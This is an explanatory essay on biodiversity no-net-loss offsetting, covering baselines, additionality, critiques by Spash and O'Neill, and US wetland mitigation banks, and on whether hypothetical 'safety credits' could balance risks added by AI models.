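# Can no-net-loss offset accounting be applied to harms from AI capabilities?

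## How no-net-loss accounting works

In biodiversity offsetting, a company that destroys habitat in one place does conservation work in another, or pays someone else to do it. The usual goal is no net loss, meaning that the measured gains at least equal the measured losses. For example, a mining company that clears a wood might restore a degraded wood nearby until that site has gained as much as the first one lost. *Biodiversity Offsets and the Challenge of Achieving No Net Loss* (Gardner et al., 2013) traces the goal to the US Clean Water Act of 1977. The phrase became popular during George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign, according to *The many meanings of no net loss in environmental policy* (Maron et al., 2018).

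At least 37 countries have laws that require or enable biodiversity offsets for some kinds of damage, and more than 100 have some provision for them, according to *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future* (Maron, von Hase and colleagues, 2025). The ecological economist Clive Spash objects that offsetting treats unlike things as equal. Maron and colleagues regard offsets as a necessary tool but acknowledge that they often fail to deliver the promised balance.

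In principle, an AI developer could use the same accounting by releasing a model that makes some harm more likely and reducing the risk of harm somewhere else by at least as much. Whether this could work depends on which losses and gains are counted, and conservationists have argued for several decades about what to count in their own offsets.

### Finding the residual loss

Developers must try to limit damage before they offset it, following a sequence of steps called the mitigation hierarchy. A widely cited version appears in the *Standard on Biodiversity Offsets* (2012) from the Business and Biodiversity Offsets Programme (BBOP), a collaboration of companies, banks, governments and conservation groups that began in 2004 and has since concluded its work (BBOP, 2018). The developer first avoids some damage by choosing where or when the works take place, then reduces the duration, intensity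 or extent of the rest, then repairs the site, and finally offsets the damage that remains.

Suppose a planned road would destroy 40 hectares of wet woodland. A different route spares 20 of them, a narrower construction corridor spares 8 more, and replanting along the verges restores 4. That leaves a residual loss of 8 hectares, and only those 8 go into the offset account.

The order matters because clearing a site is certain to cause a loss, while the gain from an offset may come late or never, as Bull, Suttle and colleagues (2013) point out in *Biodiversity offsets in theory and practice*. Gardner and colleagues conclude that offsets are rarely if ever enough on their own, and that some losses, such as extinction, cannot be offset. Maron and colleagues add that when nobody knows how to restore a rare species or habitat, there is a strong reason to avoid the damage in the first place. They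 also cite evidence that having to pay to offset any remaining damage can give developers a reason to reduce it, and that the prospect of an offset has sometimes led companies to avoid damage or cancel projects early.

### The unit and the rule of like-for-like

Comparing the 8 lost hectares with a gain elsewhere requires a common unit. Area alone is a poor unit because a hectare of old woodland and a hectare of thin scrub hold very different amounts of life. The Australian state of Victoria therefore adopted the "habitat hectare", which multiplies area by a score for the vegetation's condition and its place in the landscape. Ten hectares that score 60 per cent count as 6 habitat hectares, as do 6 hectares that score 100 per cent. England uses a different unit. Bull and colleagues stress that every such measure is a proxy. The habitat hectare does not measure genetic diversity, for example,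 and no single number captures everything people mean by biodiversity.

A unit determines how much gain a developer owes, but not what kind. Offset policies therefore add a like-for-like rule, under which a developer that destroys wet woodland must produce wet woodland. Some proposals and policies relax this rule. Bull and colleagues mention a proposal to balance the deaths of adult seabirds in fishing gear with gains in nesting habitat. Many policies accept "like for like or better", which lets a developer make up for the loss of a common habitat by improving a threatened one. Bull and colleagues find the argument for that kind of trade compelling, but Pope, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues report in *When is an offset not an offset?* that some specialists refuse to call any exchange of one kind of biodiversity for another an offset.

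Because gains are uncertain, regulators often apply a multiplier, which raises the amount of offset a developer must provide, to allow for failure, delay or distance. The largest mandatory multiplier that Bull and colleagues found was in South Africa's Western Cape, where a developer had to provide 30 hectares for each hectare of critically endangered habitat it cleared. The extra area helps when some offset sites fall short, but much less when they all fail from the same cause, because the additional hectares then produce no gains either.

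The gain also has to last at least as long as the loss. Most cleared habitat never comes back, so most offset sites need permanent legal protection and often permanent funding. Maron and colleagues note that these are sometimes missing. "Permanent" is also open to interpretation. One toolkit that Bull and colleagues cite treats "in perpetuity" as 50 to 75 years, because with a positive discount rate anything later counts for very little.

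### The baseline

The gain from an offset is the difference between the site's condition with the offset and its baseline, which is the condition it would have been in without the offset. The baseline is always hypothetical, because the offset goes ahead. If the landowner would have restored the wood anyway, the gain is zero and the developer has paid for nothing. Additionality is the requirement that the gain would not have happened without the offset.

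Restoration produces a gain by adding or improving habitat. An averted-loss offset protects habitat that planners expect to disappear, and the gain is the part of the expected loss that the protection prevents. BBOP's standard uses different baselines for losses and gains. The developer measures the loss against the condition of the project site before work began, which a surveyor can observe. The gain is measured against the predicted condition of the offset site without the offset.

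For example, a developer clears 50 hectares of a 100-hectare forest. Planners expect farmers to clear 50 hectares of another forest of the same size, and the developer pays to prevent that.

| Course of events | First forest | Second forest | New forest | Total hectares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Forecast with neither project nor offset | 100 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Project without offset | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
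| Project with averted-loss offset | 50 | 100 | 0 | 150 |
| Project with averted-loss offset and replanting | 50 | 100 | 50 | 200 |

With the averted-loss offset, 150 hectares of forest remain, the same area as was forecast without the project or the offset. This is relative no net loss. Absolute no net loss means keeping the total at the original 200 hectares. Once the developer has cleared 50 hectares, protecting existing trees cannot achieve that, so someone has to grow 50 hectares of new forest.

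The rationale for the relative version is that it holds the developer responsible only for its own 50 hectares. Simmonds et al. (2019) observe that policies for individual projects rarely intend the absolute meaning. Maron et al. (2018) think the public probably does understand it that way, and they call the phrase "no net loss" meaningless until someone specifies the comparison. Specialists disagree about which baseline to prefer. Bull and colleagues recommend one that follows existing trends, since ecosystems change whether or not anyone builds on them. Others favour a fixed past state because it is simpler and carries less risk of a wrong forecast. According to Maron and colleagues, South Africa, England and Australia's Northern Territory have chosen absolute outcomes.

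A relative balance depends on an accurate forecast. If the farmers would have cleared 10 hectares instead of 50, the true baseline is 190 hectares, and the same trade leaves the region 40 hectares below it. The developer benefits from overstating the expected decline, because a steeper decline earns more credit for each protected hectare. Offset schemes in Australia have borne out this concern. Maron and colleagues also point out that if the law would have required the farmers to offset their own clearing, protecting the second forest produces no gain, because any forest they cleared would have been replaced anyway.

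Maron et al. (2018) reject outright a business-as-usual baseline that includes development. Against that baseline, a company expected to clear 100 hectares could clear 99 and report a net gain.

### What qualifies as an offset

BBOP (2018) defines biodiversity offsets as "measurable conservation outcomes" that compensate for significant residual damage, and sets out ten principles for them. Five concern the accounting and require the developer to follow the mitigation hierarchy, accept that some losses cannot be offset, achieve no net loss, secure gains that would not otherwise have happened, and make those gains last at least as long as the damage. Under the other five, planners should consider the wider landscape, involve the people affected, share risks and rewards fairly with special regard for the rights of indigenous peoples, work openly, and draw on science and traditional knowledge.

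These definitions spread well beyond the programme's members. From 2012 the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's lender to private companies, required clients whose projects damage natural habitat to aim for no net loss where feasible. It required a net gain in the most valuable habitat. BBOP describes the corporation's definition of an offset as consistent with its own. More than seventy banks applied the corporation's standards to their own project finance.

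Pope and colleagues treat offsets as one kind of compensation. They count compensation as an offset only if it meets BBOP's principles of no net loss, additionality, limits and lasting outcomes. They also require it to be like-for-like, which BBOP endorses but doesn't list as a separate principle. A payment or good deed that doesn't meet these conditions is other compensation, which may be worth having, but nobody has shown that it balances the loss.

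BBOP's standard lists the typical reasons why a conservation project falls short:

- Nobody planned the work to achieve no net loss.
- Nobody quantified the residual losses and the achievable gains.
- The project has no mechanism for long-term implementation.
- The damage is beyond offsetting, either because it is too severe or because nobody recorded what was there before.
- The money goes to training, capacity building, research or other work that will not produce measurable conservation outcomes on the ground.

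Research does not count as a gain in itself, even though conservation depends on it. Maron and colleagues accept that an offset may need research or monitoring to succeed, but they count only the benefit that reaches the affected species or habitat. A study of a rare frog, for example, adds no gain to the account until someone acts on the findings and the frog benefits.

This rule matters for AI because research is an obvious thing for a developer to fund. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed a tax incentive for security research in its *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025). To qualify, a company would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish the findings where security allows, and maintain a public policy on scaling up its models responsibly. The spending condition resembles a test of additionality, but it measures only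 dollars spent, so a company could meet it without anyone knowing whether the risk from AI had fallen. Because ARI was proposing a subsidy, it did not need to show that gains balanced losses. If an AI developer presented the same spending as an offset, BBOP's standard would class it as other compensation.

### What an AI account would have to balance

The loss side of an AI account would record AI capability harms, meaning harm, or added risk of harm, that results from what an AI model can do, such as assist a cyberattack. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the risks of the most advanced models, distinguishes AI products that are dangerous because of where a company deploys them from general-purpose models, which can pose a threat through their underlying capabilities regardless of their intended use.

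The mitigation hierarchy applies to AI without much difficulty. An AI developer can avoid a risk by not training or not releasing a model, reduce it with safeguards and restricted access, and repair some of the damage that still occurs. To balance the risk left after these steps, called the residual risk, the developer would need a measured fall in risk elsewhere, which it might achieve by paying someone to find and fix flaws in hospitals' software. If the model led to more successful cyberattacks, a like-for-like offset would have to reduce successful cyberattacks elsewhere. The hospitals' protection would have to be additional and last as long as the model stayed in use. If the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the protection might have to last indefinitely, because nobody can recall the copies.

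The risk added by an AI model is harder to measure than forest loss, because a surveyor can count cleared hectares, whereas the risk is the chance of events that may never occur. A unit of risk would have to combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and both figures would be estimates. The baselines for the loss and the gain are also forecasts, the first of what attackers would have done without the model and the second of what would have happened to the hospitals without the repairs.

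Under biodiversity offset schemes, developers can deliver an offset themselves, pay a fee into a fund that takes over the duty, or buy units of gain from a supplier. The AI counterpart of the purchased unit would be a safety credit, a hypothetical tradable certificate for a measured reduction in AI risk, which an AI developer could buy to balance risk it adds. A safety credit is by definition linked to specific added risk, but conservation finance also uses the word "credit" more loosely. Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* cites the view of the Taskforce on Nature Markets, a coalition led by financiers, academics and conservation groups, that biodiversity credits need not be linked to specific damage. Critics told Carbon Brief that they doubt such credits differ from offsets, and wondered whether investors would still want credits that could not support a claim of neutrality.

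No jurisdiction appears to run a no-net-loss scheme for AI. California's law on advanced models, SB 53, relies on companies to disclose their safety practices and on public bodies to verify them. It has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models must judge whether a model's risks are acceptable and take immediate action if they are not. The safeguards in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, such as monitoring, refusal training and phased access, apply to the model and the systems around it. They do not include an equal reduction in risk elsewhere. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes in outline a closer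 scheme of tradable permits for computing power, but these would limit an activity without certifying that risk had fallen anywhere else.

Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of advanced AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, suggests five approaches, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention, but not offsets. The committee puts the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among the gaps in British policy. An offset scheme would need those definitions before it began, to establish which residual risks an AI developer may offset and which it must avoid.

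## Spash's critique and the incommensurability of losses and gains

An offset account balances only if a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. Clive Spash, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, rejects that idea in *Bulldozing biodiversity* (2015), an article aimed largely at other conservationists. He argues that conservationists who accept such trades help justify the destruction they want to prevent. Other critics reach a similar conclusion for different reasons, some specific to wild places and some that would apply to any scheme that sets harm against benefit, including one for AI.

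### Spash's argument

Spash starts from mainstream economists' explanation of habitat loss, which he describes in *Environmental Values in Conservation* (2017), the transcript of his 2015 lecture to conservation biologists. In this account, companies clear forests because nature has no market price, which makes clearing profitable. Their remedy is to work out what habitat is worth and make companies and governments count it. Each extra hectare of habitat brings some benefit, and its cost is whatever people could have done with the land instead. The best amount of habitat is the area at which the benefit of the last hectare equals its cost.

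This theory also implies that a region can have too much habitat. Suppose a region has H hectares, and the last of them brings a benefit of 100 − H euros a year and costs H euros in lost building land. Benefit and cost are equal at 50 hectares, so under this theory a region with 80 should clear 30. If demand for housing then adds 20 euros to the cost of every hectare, the theory's best amount falls to 40, and the region should clear another 10, although the benefits of habitat have not changed. Spash calls this "optimal extinction", a phrase he used in the title of the working-paper version, *Bulldozing Biodiversity: The Economics of Optimal Extinction* (2015).

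Trading habitat requires treating it as a commodity, and Spash thinks this happens earlier than most conservationists realise. People first treat a living place as an object, then as a means to an end, and then score it in a physical unit. They can then exchange one site for another, which Spash counts as the first stage of commodity exchange. Money values, private property rights, markets and financial derivatives come later. He places France's offset scheme at the first stage, so in his view a conservationist who supports offsets but refuses to put a price on nature has already accepted trading it. Friends of the Earth Europe makes a similar criticism in *Selling Nature* (2026), objecting that the European Commission's July 2025 roadmap for nature credits turns ecosystems into assets and biodiversity into tradable units.

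Spash next claims that the trades serve developers. He told the conference that markets send resources to whoever pays most, and that the rich and powerful can pay most. He cited the economist Joan Martinez-Alier's remark that the poor sell cheaply. An offset also presents destruction as one side of a balanced exchange, which gives the developer a reason to go ahead. Spash concludes that economic logic legitimises habitat loss instead of preventing it.

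Supporters often recommend economic arguments as a practical replacement for moral ones. Spash answers that mainstream economics itself rests on a moral theory, utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences for welfare. According to Spash and Aslaksen (2014), in *Re-establishing an Ecological Discourse in the Policy Debate over How to Value*, once every choice becomes a trade-off, this theory treats harm as a cost that a payment can in principle compensate, and an act as good if it leaves a net gain after the victims are compensated. Spash thinks this misunderstands harm, because a benefit to one person does not cancel an injury to another. In the lecture he mocked economists who, as he put it, weighed future drownings in China against extra days of golf in America.

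A further premise is that people's preferences, backed by money, determine what has value. On this premise, a species that nobody will pay for has no value, and a species that people value only for its usefulness loses its protection when a cheaper substitute appears. Spash and Aslaksen give the example of economic ornithology, which produced more than 1,000 studies between 1880 and 1920 calculating the value of birds' services. Farmers later replaced those services with insecticides and pesticides, and the studies did not save the birds.

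Spash predicts that conservationists who think in these terms "will be forced from one compromise to another" until they can no longer protect anything. He says they will also have abandoned the relationships with nature that made them conservationists.

Offset rules fit the theory less closely than Spash suggests. Victoria's habitat hectares score vegetation, not willingness to pay. A rule of absolute no net loss also conflicts with optimal extinction. In the example above, the economist would let the region's habitat shrink from 50 hectares to 40 when building land became more valuable, whereas the offset rule would require whoever cleared the 10 hectares to grow 10 more. Spash's case against money valuation therefore applies only partly to offsets. He challenges them more directly by arguing that one habitat cannot replace another, and that people who get used to trading lose the will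 to refuse a trade.

### Surveys of people who refuse to trade

Spash tested the economists' premises with contingent valuation surveys, in which researchers ask people how much they would pay for something that has no market price. Economists usually treat the answers as a rate of exchange between money and nature, but Spash wanted to know whether respondents accepted any such rate.

Someone who refuses to accept harm to nature at any price has what economists call a lexicographic preference. The term refers to dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only when their first letters match. Similarly, money matters to this person only when two options protect nature equally well.

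Spash ran his first survey with Nick Hanley in the early 1990s, for the Forestry Commission in Scotland. According to Spash's web page *Biodiversity & Ecosystems*, the results cast doubt on such surveys because of these refusals and what respondents knew about biodiversity. A later survey was about re-creating fenland in East Anglia to protect birds. When Spash asked people to explain the sums they had offered, more than 37 per cent agreed that endangered species "have a right to life which cannot be traded against economic considerations". Spash and Aslaksen do not report how many people were surveyed, and Spash's account of his other surveys gives neither the number surveyed nor a comparable share.

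The World Bank then commissioned Spash to study coral reefs in Jamaica and Curaçao. By his account, the bank first wanted him to disprove his earlier results but later agreed to let him explore them. The project's managers also asked for a total value for the reefs, which he was reluctant to calculate because his own work had weakened his trust in such numbers.

Some people who believe a species has an untradable right to life still named a sum. Spash thinks they were contributing to a good cause, as they might to a charity, and that economists mistook the donation for a price. If he is right, the sums don't measure what would make up for losing the birds. Economists also can't include these people in an average, because no finite payment would compensate them. Spash and Aslaksen complain that researchers have often responded by excluding large numbers of respondents.

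The fenland result is better evidence against using prices than against using offsets. The statement rules out trading a species against economic considerations, but people who agreed with it might still accept a new fen in place of an old one if the birds did equally well there. Others might refuse that too, but the survey did not distinguish between their reasons.

### No common scale

One reason to refuse an offset is that the loss and the gain are incommensurable, meaning that nobody can measure both on a single scale. People can often compare incommensurable values anyway. A planner can judge that an ancient wood matters more than ten parking spaces without giving either a score.

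The lexicographic preference shows the difference, because it ranks every pair of options but no single score can reproduce the ranking if nature and money both vary continuously. Each level of nature would need its own interval of scores to hold all the possible sums of money, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would then contain a fraction that no other interval contained, which is impossible because there are more levels of nature than fractions.

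In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz reserved the word "incommensurable" for a harder case, in which neither option is better and the two are not equal. Suppose a planner cannot rank an ancient wood above or below a wet meadow, and then one more pair of lapwings nests in the meadow. If the two sites had been exactly equal, the extra pair would make the meadow better, so if the planner still cannot rank them, they were never equal.

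This is a problem for an offset scheme, which has to determine how much gain a developer must provide. A much larger meadow might be clearly better than the wood, and the developer could then claim to have more than replaced it. But no particular size makes the meadow equal to the wood, so any figure the regulator picks is arbitrary.

The like-for-like rule avoids part of the difficulty by keeping each trade within one kind of habitat. A regulator could go further by comparing the two sites separately on species, tree age and soil condition, and allowing the trade only if the offset did at least as well on every measure. This would require no exchange rate between the measures, but it would forbid most trades. The philosopher John O'Neill, in *Life Beyond Capital*, observes that it is typically impossible to create a new site with the same biodiversity as an old one. Two sites may both be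 "mixed woodland" but contain different ranges of species, so much of the argument over offsets is about how to describe what is being exchanged.

This objection applies to harms from AI as well as to harms to nature. A regulator can count deaths and set those from one cause against those from another, but privacy has no obvious unit, and there is no agreed rate at which better protection of medical records makes up for a death. The problem is at least as hard for loss of control over AI, because people who could no longer correct or stop an advanced system would also lose the means of repairing other harms. Under a like-for-like rule, a developer whose model made several kinds of harm more likely would owe a separate gain for each.

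### Rights that forbid the trade

Even a perfect common measure of losses and gains would not satisfy someone who believes that the victim has a right not to be harmed. Suppose a factory's negligence kills one worker, and the owner's donation to a hospital saves two patients. The loss and the gain are both measured in lives, and the net gain is one life. The owner has still wronged the worker, and the donation does not undo that wrong.

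For nature, this objection also assumes that species, animals or ecosystems have rights, or a moral standing that works like rights. Spash and Aslaksen quote the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, according to which every form of life warrants respect "regardless of its worth to man". People who accept this must still decide who holds the right. An offset that keeps a species' population healthy may respect a right to survive held by the species, but no offset can respect a right to live held by each animal, because clearing the site kills the animals that live there.

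Few people doubt that human beings have rights, so the objection is stronger for deaths and privacy than for habitat. A company that publishes one patient's medical records cannot make up for it by encrypting another's. But harm from AI capabilities usually starts as a risk spread over many people, and it is less clear whether an action violates rights when nobody is certain to suffer from it. If imposing any risk of death without consent violated a right, driving a car would violate rights. The objection is strongest when the victims are known in advance, or when the risk is grave and the people exposed to it have had no say. Loss of control over AI fits the second description because it would affect people who had never used the technology or agreed to its development.

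Offset standards such as BBOP's can partly accommodate rights by limiting what a developer may offset. Spash and Aslaksen would rely on limits much more heavily. Following the economist K. William Kapp, they suggest that societies first agree on minimum standards that nobody may breach, instead of treating every loss as negotiable.

### Attachment to a particular thing

O'Neill's main objection, in *What is lost through no net loss* (2019), is that no-net-loss policies lose goods that matter to human well-being, even if planners maintain the total stock of what they call natural capital. His earlier essay *Life Beyond Capital* explains why. The objection doesn't depend on nature having rights or on a dispute about units.

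O'Neill distinguishes between *de re* and *de dicto* valuing. He illustrates the difference with a joke in which the actress Zsa Zsa Gabor says she keeps her husband young and healthy by getting a new one every five years. Listeners first assume that she values the health of a particular man, which would be *de re* valuing. In fact she values having some healthy young man as her husband, which is *de dicto* valuing, so she loses nothing when another man who fits that description replaces him.

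People properly value many things as particular objects, and not only for their use. Any hammer will do for driving nails, but another hammer may not replace one that belonged to the owner's father. O'Neill treats energy as replaceable. Most people want warmth and transport and do not care about any particular lump of coal, so wind power can replace coal. Offset policy treats biodiverse sites the same way. It assumes that people value having enough sites with certain qualities, when they may value a particular site.

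O'Neill's example is Smithy Wood near Sheffield, a twenty-acre wood about 800 years old that was threatened by a planned motorway service area. The proposal included up to 600 acres of new and existing woodland as compensation, up to thirty times the area. Local people objected partly because a new wood would not have the same mix of 121 plant species. But O'Neill thinks something would be lost even if it did, since no other wood could have this one's history. A multiplier can allow for the risk that some new trees die, but it cannot replace the particular place that people cared about.

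O'Neill also quotes a letter from a villager in India's Narmada valley, where a planned dam threatened the writer's community. The villager asks, rhetorically, what price the state would put on the river, the gods and the community's way of life. Citing Raz, O'Neill argues that some relationships partly consist in refusing to price them, so that someone willing to sell a friendship for the right sum isn't really a friend.

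The philosopher Neil Sinclair (2013) makes a related point by comparing restored habitats to art forgeries. A forgery is worth less than the original because of how it came to exist, and if nature is similar, a restored habitat could be worth less than an old one that looks the same. Sinclair's point would hold even for a wood that nobody had ever visited, whereas O'Neill's depends on people having a relationship with the place.

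O'Neill accepts that the loss of a loved place may sometimes be justified when a development meets vital needs, though he thinks a motorway service station is a trivial case. He rejects the claim that a gain elsewhere cancels the loss. Decisions are therefore still possible when losses are incommensurable. A government can decide to build a hospital on the site of an old wood, give its reasons and acknowledge what it destroyed, but it cannot truthfully report that there was no net loss.

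The objection applies to people at least as well as to places. When a family's daughter dies, a stranger's survival does not replace her, whatever the total number of deaths. The objection is weaker for equipment, because a hospital that loses a server in a cyberattack mostly wants a working replacement. Privacy falls in between, because a person may not care which bank holds an account number but may care a great deal about a particular letter.

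At Smithy Wood, local people knew which wood the developer would fell, but when an AI developer releases a model, usually nobody knows whom it will harm. The account at that stage contains only probabilities, which makes exchanging harms for gains look easier, even though the victims will be particular people.

O'Neill also points out that even someone who values things only *de dicto*, as whatever fits a description, has no substitute when just one thing fits it. His example is Lonesome George, the last Pinta Island tortoise, whom even a biologist who cared only about the population's survival could not replace. Humanity's control over its own future is unique in the same way, so a developer whose AI ended that control could not make up for the loss. At most, the developer could try beforehand to lower the probability of losing control from some other source.

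### Different winners and losers

Losses and gains can also balance in total while some people end up worse off. Suppose a developer fells a wood that 500 villagers use and plants a better one in the next county, where 900 people can reach it. In total, 400 more people have access to a wood, but the 500 villagers have lost theirs. Economists often judge such changes by the Kaldor–Hicks test, which a change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do.

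In practice, the people who lose out often have little power. *No net loss for people and biodiversity* warns that badly planned offsets can make poverty worse, and that their effects vary with location, gender and livelihood. It proposes a "no-worse-off" principle for people, in addition to balancing biodiversity losses and gains. Mancini, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Biodiversity offsets perform poorly for both people and nature*, suggest that future schemes consider communities with poor access to high-quality environments.

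Planners can do more about this objection than about O'Neill's. They can keep the offset near the damage, ask the people who used the site what they need, and pay those who still lose. These measures are limited by the land available for offsets. According to a civil society statement published by the World Rainforest Movement (2024), governments' and companies' pledges to remove carbon using land total 1,200 million hectares. The campaigners argue that adding biodiversity offsets to this would displace people and undermine food production.

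Offsetting harms from AI can also distribute losses unequally. If an AI model helps criminals attack hospitals in Brazil and its developer pays to secure hospitals in Germany, the total number of attacks may stay the same, but Brazilian patients bear the loss. Correcting this would be harder than in the case of the wood, because a planner can find the villagers, whereas an AI developer often cannot tell who will be attacked or in which country. Loss of control over AI would harm everyone, although the profit from taking the risk would still go to a few people.

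### Whether offsets are a "license to trash"

Beyond the objections to the trade itself, Spash and several others fear its political effect, because people who have learned to see damage as balanced by gains may stop opposing it. Takacs (2018), who also makes a case for offsetting, discusses this objection as a "license to trash".

Apostolopoulou and Adams, in *Biodiversity offsetting and conservation*, describe four ways in which offsetting changes how people think about nature. It breaks nature into measurable, exchangeable units and ignores where those units are. It also turns conservation into a trade in credits and ties it to development and economic growth. Once the question becomes which unit or multiplier to use, experts can settle it, and opponents of a project no longer have an obvious place to argue that it should not happen. Ives and Bekessy, in *The ethics of offsetting nature*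 (2015), add that moral objections hinder the destruction of biodiversity, and that offsetting may increase the damage by weakening those objections.

*Taming a wicked problem*, a review of controversies over offsetting, reports that companies increasingly use offsets to gain a "social license to operate", meaning public tolerance of their activities. O'Neill notes that supporters invoked no net loss to justify Britain's High Speed 2 railway and Rio Tinto's mining in Madagascar. He also points to a conflict of interest for conservation groups that earn money from offsets. A protected forest has value as an offset only while somebody is destroying habitat elsewhere, so these groups come to depend on the destruction. BirdLife International, for example, partnered with Rio Tinto to design and manage the company's offsets in Madagascar.

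All this gives developers and some conservationists a motive, but it does not establish that more habitat disappears as a result. To establish that, researchers have to compare rates of damage with and without an offset policy. Studies in New South Wales and Florida made such comparisons and found no link between offset policy and rates of damage. Sometimes the cost of an offset deters damage instead.

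The two effects could both be real and cancel out. If the cost of offsets stops 10 projects out of 100, and the promise of offsets wins approval for 10 others, the rate of damage stays the same but different sites survive. A comparison of rates would also miss a slow change in what the public will tolerate. Even so, the strong version of the charge predicts more destruction, and neither study found it. For now, it is reasonable to suspect that offsets give particular projects a "license to trash", but it is unproven that offset policies do so in general.

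The same suspicion would arise for AI, because it concerns regulators, companies and public opinion and has little to do with ecology. But the evidence from Florida and New South Wales may not apply to AI, because offsets there were part of systems in which officials could refuse permission to damage a site. Where an AI developer needs no permission to release a model, an offset has less of a barrier to weaken, and a compulsory offset would add a new cost. The danger would be greater where a company might otherwise have held a model back, because a purchased safety credit could help managers who wanted to release the model overrule colleagues who did not.

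### What might happen without offsets

Critics of offsets have to compare them with what would replace them. Bull (2026), in *Nature finance*, argues that without offsets or something equivalent, policy could return to a time when nobody quantified either the damage or the compensation. He thinks the compensation almost certainly fell short then. Bull, who led the 2013 review of offset theory, wants the use of offsets limited but urges governments not to abolish them, partly because conservation would lose a source of funding.

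His argument does not refute O'Neill's. A count of hectares cannot capture what Smithy Wood meant to the people who knew it. But if officials refuse to count anything because some values cannot be counted, the developer may fell the wood and plant nothing. Spash's political argument has a similar weakness. It assumes that opponents would stop more projects if offsets were unavailable, but where they would have lost anyway, an imperfect offset leaves more habitat than no offset.

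Maron and colleagues reply differently, arguing that critics hold offsets to a stricter test than other conservation work. Suppose a charity protects a forest and prevents the loss of 30 hectares. Most people would call that a success. If a developer owes 50 hectares and its offset prevents the loss of only 30, the offset has failed. The comparison shows that a failed offset can still be useful conservation work. But the stricter test is appropriate, because the charity destroyed nothing, while the developer got permission to clear a site by promising 50 hectares.

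Bull's point about measurement also does not settle whether anyone has to trade losses for gains. Norway's Nature Index, which Spash and Aslaksen describe, combines 300 indicators of biodiversity and compares each with a reference state. Its designers chose to report nine major habitats separately instead of producing a single headline number. The first results showed forests doing relatively badly, which set off a public debate about forestry policy. The index makes losses visible without letting a gain in the mountains offset a loss in the sea.

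A government could treat AI developers similarly. It could require them to estimate the risks their models add, publish separate figures for each kind of harm, and help pay to protect likely victims. These payments would be other compensation, and a developer that made them could not justifiably claim that its model had added no net risk.

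## Tradable habitat credits in the United States and England

The United States and England use their measurements of habitat to run markets, unlike Norway, whose nature index isn't used for trading. A landowner restores habitat, a regulator decides how many units the gain is worth, and a developer who has destroyed habitat elsewhere buys enough units to meet a legal obligation. A market in safety credits would also need a seller, a regulator and a buyer.

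### How a wetland bank earns and sells credits

Anyone who wants to fill in an American wetland for housing, a road or an airport generally needs a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act. In 1990 the Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency made no net loss of wetlands their guiding principle for reviewing applications. An applicant must follow the mitigation hierarchy, and can then compensate for the remaining loss by restoring a wetland, buying credits from a mitigation bank or paying into an in-lieu fee programme.

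A mitigation bank is a site where a firm, usually private, creates, restores, improves or preserves wetland to sell the gains as credits. According to *Evaluation of Wetland Area Gains and Losses* (Inkinen, Coria and colleagues, 2023), the firm signs an agreement with the regulators that sets performance standards, monitoring requirements, liability and the number of credits the site can earn. A team of state and federal agencies, led by the Corps, oversees the bank. When the site meets its standards, the regulators release credits for the firm to sell. Approval usually takes two to five years and the whole project about ten, so the firm spends heavily before it knows how many developers will want its credits.

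The number of credits depends on the type of work and on an assessment of what the wetland does, such as how much water it can store. The Corps tells each developer how many credits to buy and of what kind. The developer negotiates a price with a bank, and the Corps deducts the credits from the bank's balance in a ledger so the bank cannot sell them again. Developers may buy only from banks whose "service area" includes the damaged site. These areas roughly follow river basins, which average 1,800 square kilometres (Vaz, Coria and Inkinen 2026, *Environmental offsetting*).

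Buying credits also transfers liability to the bank. A developer that restores its own wetland remains responsible if the site dries out, but one that buys credits has met its obligation. Regulators benefit because they can inspect one large site instead of many small ones. In Vaz and colleagues' data, the average damaged site covers 1.35 hectares and the average bank covers almost 200.

The transfer protects wetlands only if the bank can pay for repairs and someone keeps checking the site. The agreements therefore include financial assurances, and a permanent legal restriction prevents later owners from developing the land. But monitoring is typically required for only five years, which Inkinen and colleagues consider too short to guarantee that a restoration will last.

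In-lieu fee programmes serve places where developers have no suitable bank. Only government agencies and non-profit organisations may run them. The programme pools developers' fees to fund a restoration project later. It may not yet have chosen a site when a developer pays, so a wetland can be destroyed when only money and a plan exist to offset the loss.

Regulators originally preferred developers to restore wetland on or near the damaged site, because much of a wetland's value depends on where it is. Reviews in 2001 and 2005 found that these projects often failed and that many developers did not comply. A 2008 federal rule therefore made banks the preferred method. Maron and colleagues note that the rule also held all offset providers to the same standards, whereas banks had previously faced stricter ones than developers. Developers' own projects fell from about 60 per cent of compensation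 in 2008 to 33 per cent in 2015–2020, when banks provided 51 per cent and fee programmes 16 per cent. By December 2020, 1,091 banks were selling wetland credits.

### Why the wetlands still shrank

Inkinen and colleagues used satellite and aerial images to measure new wetland at 400 private banks founded between 2001 and 2020. To test whether the gains were additional, they compared the banks with 141 sites whose owners had applied to open a bank and then withdrawn, often because of an ownership dispute or possible effects on neighbouring land. New wetland covered only about 4 per cent of the land at the withdrawn sites. Opening a bank raised the wetland share of a site by 20 to 26 percentage points, depending on the estimation method, so most of the new wetland would not have appeared without the banks. Few offset schemes have evidence this good, although the approved sites may have differed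 from the withdrawn ones in ways the images don't show.

Wetland area still fell under the programme because banks earn credits for improving existing wetlands as well as for creating new ones. Suppose a developer destroys 100 acres and buys credits for 150 acres of conservation work. If only 40 per cent of that work creates new wetland, 60 acres are gained and the total area falls by 40, even though everyone has followed the rules.

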